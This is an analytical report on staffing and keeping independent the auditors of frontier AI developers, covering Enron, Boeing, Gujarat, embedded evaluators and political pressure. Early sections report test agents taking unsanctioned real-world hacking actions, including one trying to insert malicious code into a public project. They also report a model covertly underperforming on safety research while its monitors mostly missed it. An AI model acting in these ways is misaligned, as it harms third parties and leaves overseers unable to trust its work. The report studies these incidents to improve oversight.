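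Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing took harmful actions against real people and organisations. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the limits of the exercise, and the institute counted 19 separate actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

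| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures suggest that Mythos 5 was much more prone to such behaviour in this exercise, at about one run in five, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen elsewhere. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort, and the runs were not independent because some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online.

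The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. The agents therefore hadn't escaped from anything, and the institute accepts that its choices partly enabled the incident. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

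On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs, told the affected parties and worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind. The institute had published its account by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the case.

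Detection was the weak point, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise and the behaviour had begun up to three days before the alert. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only a person's alertness stopped the agent from succeeding.

It has since announced several changes:

- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and network controls will limit what agents can reach.
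- Monitoring will follow tests as they run and be able to block actions that go out of bounds.
- Test designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will check that each task has a permitted solution.
- The institute is searching its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

Tighter controls, such as restricted internet access, may make an agent look less capable than a real attacker's agent would. The institute still hopes to keep its tests realistic, and it already used such controls in all its other evaluations.

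The incident means that the staffing estimate has to include some people who will never test a model. Even in the starting case of 32 releases a year, tests would be running in most weeks. Keeping one person on call around the clock takes about five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works around 35 to 40. Those five would add nearly a third to the team of 17 testers.

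### When the tool comes from the company under examination

The institute reviewed its 122 runs with both automated scanning and human experts. Automated review is even harder to avoid in larger cases. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to review most of their 1,300 transcripts. A public body with a few dozen staff would probably also rely on AI models for this work, and the most capable ones come from the companies it oversees.

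In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that this can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and didn't say so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

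OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. An open refusal would also have harmed an auditor much less, because the auditor could have switched to another tool. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company didn't find its exact cause.

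The finding may not apply to reading transcripts for a regulator, which is a different task and might raise fewer ethical doubts. But a regulator still couldn't safely assume that Astra would do it well, especially if the transcripts came from Astra itself or a closely related model.

An agency could repeat OpenAI's comparison on its own work, but the trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level, the agency would need about 490 independent graded items under each description. It would also have to repeat the trial for every new model it adopted.

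Planting known cases among the transcripts is cheaper. If the agency hides 50 real examples of misconduct among thousands of ordinary transcripts and the model finds 45, the model misses about 10% of such cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 22%. The examples should come from past incidents, because a model might recognise invented ones as a test. This method measures only how well the model finds kinds of misconduct that people have already caught.

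Using models from two rival developers helps if the models make different mistakes. If the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it doesn't depend on a developer's service, but that model may be less capable than the ones whose records it has to check. The agency should pay for the models it uses. Paying for the $400,000 of model use that the Hugging Face investigators accepted for free would take about 4% of the American center's annual budget.

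People still have to read some of the records. If they read a random sample of 300 transcripts that the model has cleared and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the cleared transcripts contain misconduct that a careful reader would notice. At 20 minutes per transcript, reading the sample takes one person 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. Transcripts as long as those from the Hugging Face attack would take far longer.

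## Who should do the work and how they stay independent

Even an agency with good engineers and its own computers can end up reporting what a company wants, if the company decides what the engineers see or what they may publish. An auditor is independent when nobody with a stake in the result can influence it. Companies can gain that influence through five decisions:

- who selects the auditor, because a company with a choice can pick the one most likely to approve
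- who pays, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient
- who sets the scope, because even an honest auditor will miss a problem in a system that is off limits
- who controls publication, because a finding that stays private puts little pressure on anyone
- where the auditor may work next, because people tend to go easy on a future employer.

An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. METR takes no money from the developers it assesses, but those developers choose what to show it. Taxpayers pay a government engineer's salary, but the engineer may hope to get a job at a developer that pays several times as much.

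Some of the best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with nearly 500 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the usual rules tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

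The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change helped most. Repeat measurements would also be harder for AI than for chimneys, where a second technician can put a probe in the same place. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive.

### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues propose a market of private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit. Outsiders can't judge a model's safety from published documents alone, because many of the relevant facts have to stay secret and take expertise to interpret. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict contracts, and could do the same with these auditors. Private auditors can also hire quickly, and a change of government doesn't close them down.

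Two premises of the argument need testing: that auditors can stay honest when the companies they audit are their customers, and that governments can't supply all the expertise themselves.

#### What happened at Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

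Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose finance chief had worked on that audit within the past year. The act created a nonprofit, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that inspects audit firms and can punish them, but companies still pay their own auditors.

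The board's inspections are a rough measure of how well this works. Inspectors found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, down from 46% a year earlier. At the four largest firms the figure was 20%. Inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a lack of evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. But these rates are high after two decades of supervision, in a field with far more settled standards than AI has.

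Auditors can also influence the body that inspects them. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired people from its inspector, the PCAOB, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to examine. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle this and a separate case of staff cheating on exams.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, so they too seem wary of having companies pay for their own audits.

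#### Whether governments can build the expertise

Brundage and colleagues claim only that private auditors would save the public from relying *entirely* on governments. The UK institute built up a technical staff of over 100 in less than three years, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that governments can't do this work at all. METR has about 35 employees in total, according to Gyges's critical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Private evaluators recruit from the same small group of people as governments do, and they lack the classified knowledge that some tests need.

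Britain is only one case, and the American center couldn't take on the work today. But that is mostly because of its budget, which Congress could change. The premise is more plausible as a claim about speed and volume, because private firms could probably expand faster than a ministry if the number of audits doubled in a year.

A government can also use private experts without letting the company choose them. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing eight developers once a year would cost at least $8 million. That is most of the American center's budget, but it would be a negligible fee for the developers. They could pay into a common fund, and the agency would pick the auditors, set the scope and receive the reports, much as in Gujarat. The agency would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a bad audit.

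### Direct public auditing

Stein and colleagues first ask how critical an audit is, which depends on how uncertain the risk is, how badly it could hurt outsiders, how expensive the company's claims are to check, and how much damage a leak of the evidence could do. The more critical the audit, the more they favour a public body or an auditor appointed by one. They then ask who has, or could build, the necessary staff, skills and access, which matters more when an audit is less critical. Finally, they match auditors to each stage of the work: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it.

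Four factors favour having a public auditor test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent: nobody knows the risk precisely, the victims would be third parties, a thorough test needs deep access to the model, and the test questions are dangerous to publish. These factors apply much less to checking that the company records who approved each release, which an accounting firm could do.

Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors under public oversight would handle black-box tests and audit governance and security. Leaving security audits to private auditors is debatable, because intelligence agencies know more than most private firms about how hostile states steal secrets.

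This logic is based on a study of nine industries. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and officials only judge the auditors, while in aviation public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. Some of the study's measures are crude. For example, it gauges public concern about an industry partly by counting Google News results, and uncertainty about the industry's risks by the length of the relevant technical standards. More importantly, it doesn't measure how well the auditors do their work, and assumes that oversight works when the auditor's qualities suit the conditions.

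#### Delegation at Boeing

Aviation is a hard test of that assumption. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft but delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Roughly 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

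Boeing selected and paid these employees and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, which congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't learn this in time. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

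Delegation can work. American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before the crashes, under largely the same arrangement. It failed here because the FAA relied on people at Boeing to tell it about a change, and no longer followed the design closely enough to discover the change itself. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform but gave the FAA a say over which employees do the work, set penalties for companies that interfere with them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

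The case also makes "heavy" public involvement less reassuring, because the FAA was heavily involved in certifying the 737 MAX overall and still missed the part that mattered. An AI regulator that delegates most of its testing should keep doing some of the difficult tests itself, as Stein and colleagues also recommend, so that its staff learn what to ask.

### Evaluators embedded by agreement

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They can watch training as it happens and notice things nobody thought to disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems.

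Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team also received company equipment and a workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

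| Assessor | Company | What it examines, and with what access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks in general; six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two public reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
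| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks on site | Same as METR at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

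At OpenAI, METR can decide what to look for, but only within one reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by reward. If a smaller run produced a more dangerous habit, METR would have no reason to come across it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, shares this view but still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily.

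Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The essay cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign, but an assessor whose client may make another offer has an incentive to please that client.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. According to The Next Web, however, Anthropic pays Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, and said when it announced the deal that such arrangements should not work this way.

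#### The fight over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two anonymous people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's summary of the investigation, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), the companies wanted this control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

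The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One idea discussed was to have employees watch the evaluators work, which would probably make candid conversations rarer. Another was to ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. That is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would stop METR from comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, and such comparisons are one of the main things a regulator needs.

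Both companies gave Reuters a milder account. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it reviews and signs off reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose any large cuts. An unfortunate side effect of Anthropic's rule is that a new and more critical evaluator would face tighter control than one the company already trusts.

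Companies and auditors may disagree about redactions even when both act in good faith, because a company's most valuable secrets may also be the best evidence of risk. For example, a description of how a developer rewards its agents during training could help a competitor, but it could also explain why the agents cheat. Apollo Research's terms let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and METR had a similar right in its November review of Anthropic. Such explanations let readers know that information is missing, although readers still can't tell what was removed.

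Apollo Research can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. For example, an engineer might mention that the team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, a decision that no document records. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule helps keep gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI control over the kind of evidence that most often explains why a decision went wrong.

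Delaying publication is easier to justify than most redactions. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and OpenAI's principles ask for similar time to fix findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But a frontier developer may have a new model by then. METR's review of Anthropic's models as of 15 July appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. Any delay should therefore have a fixed end, and shouldn't stop the assessor from telling a regulator immediately.

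#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts free use of developers' models, which is worth a lot of money. Of its recent funding, $10 million came through a RAND Corporation programme backed by Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

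Some of these points are stronger than others. The funding route is indirect, and Gyges concedes there is no proof of an understanding behind it. Social ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, though an accounting firm would have to take close ones seriously. METR has never claimed to be an auditor, and it has published conclusions Anthropic might not have liked, such as its view that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

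The objection that a company can end the arrangement is much harder to answer. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies approved which private information could be published, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected how hard it resisted redactions. Evaluators who were better paid or less friendly with company staff would be in the same position if the company could still end the arrangement.

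Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to "verify" or "audit" much, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because readers know roughly what it means, but an AI evaluator's opinion depends on disputed judgements, so other researchers need to see the evidence. If Cotra is right, publishing the evidence matters more than who evaluates it, and redacting it while leaving the verdict intact does more damage than it seems to.

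### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) covers both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

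The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an assessor something important. Whether the dismissal was fair depends on what the rule forbade, whether the employee had been told to help the assessor, and how the company treats similar breaches that don't embarrass it. None of this is clear from the public accounts.

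Other employees may become more careful even if they don't know who was right. An engineer who isn't sure which answers are allowed may give none, or may ask a manager to sit in. California's SB 53 offers little help because it protects the employees it covers when they report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to a private assessor. An engineer could therefore take a risk by telling METR something that the law would protect if said to a state official.

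Legislators could extend the protection to assessors that a public body has accredited. Companies could act sooner by telling staff in writing which subjects they may discuss with an assessor and promising not to punish honest mistakes. Assessors would also need to be able to interview people without a manager present and keep the interviewees' names confidential. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

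### Evaluators placed by law

The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the companies couldn't choose them or send them away. Amodei compared Anthropic's voluntary arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison would be accurate only under a law of this kind.

Bank supervision also gives the draft's supporters a reason for caution. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to examine its work. His 2009 report found its supervisors too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Someone who spends years in a company's offices, working alongside its staff, may start to see problems as the company does, even on a government salary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its resident inspectors can stay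 at one nuclear power station. An AI agency could rotate its evaluators in the same way, though it would lose some of their knowledge of the company each time.

In a mixed arrangement, the law could require each developer to host evaluators, and a public body could appoint people from organisations like METR or Apollo Research to some of those positions. These organisations would keep their expertise and gain a right to remain at the developer.

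### When the danger comes from the state

A government that can legally enter a company, read its files and publish damaging findings could also use those powers to punish the company for something else. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

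The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

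Both rulings could survive because the cases concern different laws. Together they illustrate a problem that any audit body would face, which is that a government can have both a plausible technical reason for an action and a retaliatory motive. The technical reason here would also apply to many of Anthropic's competitors, since any developer that runs and updates its own models has some ability to influence them. A safety auditor might count that ability in a company's favour, because it lets the company fix a dangerous fault. So a file that an auditor compiled to assess safety could easily be used to justify retaliation.

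Private auditors are also subject to political pressure. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. It is fair to ask evaluators to disclose those ties, but a government that accredits auditors could also use them as a pretext to exclude an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

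The simplest safeguard is to publish the criteria before the test and apply them to every developer. If an agency decides that remote updates are a security risk, it should have to list every model with that feature. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence, and the standard procedures they propose would help. They would also let a company correct factual errors in a draft but give it no say over the conclusions.

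The law should also limit how an audit body shares evidence. It could require the body to get a court order, or at least a written request that it later publishes, before passing a company's files to the military, prosecutors or a procurement office. The body couldn't keep the files confidential in every case, because an auditor who finds evidence of a serious crime or an imminent attack has to tell someone. A different body should decide on penalties, so that the auditors have no stake in a finding of guilt.

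Protecting the auditors' jobs is harder, at least in the United States. Fixed terms and a budget from a set fee make it more difficult for a president to punish an unwelcome report. But the Supreme Court struck down part of the PCAOB members' protection from dismissal in 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission removed the board's chair in 2021. Fixed terms also would not prevent informal pressure like that described by former officials at the American AI center. A duty to publish instructions from politicians would at least make such pressure visible. Similarly, a British minister who overrules a department's most senior official on spending must do so in writing, and the government normally publishes the instruction.

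It also helps if more than one body can examine the same model. If an American agency declared one developer uniquely dangerous, the UK institute or a private evaluator could repeat the tests and publish a different result if they found one. They could do this only if the agency disclosed enough of its method and the developer gave them the same access the agency had.
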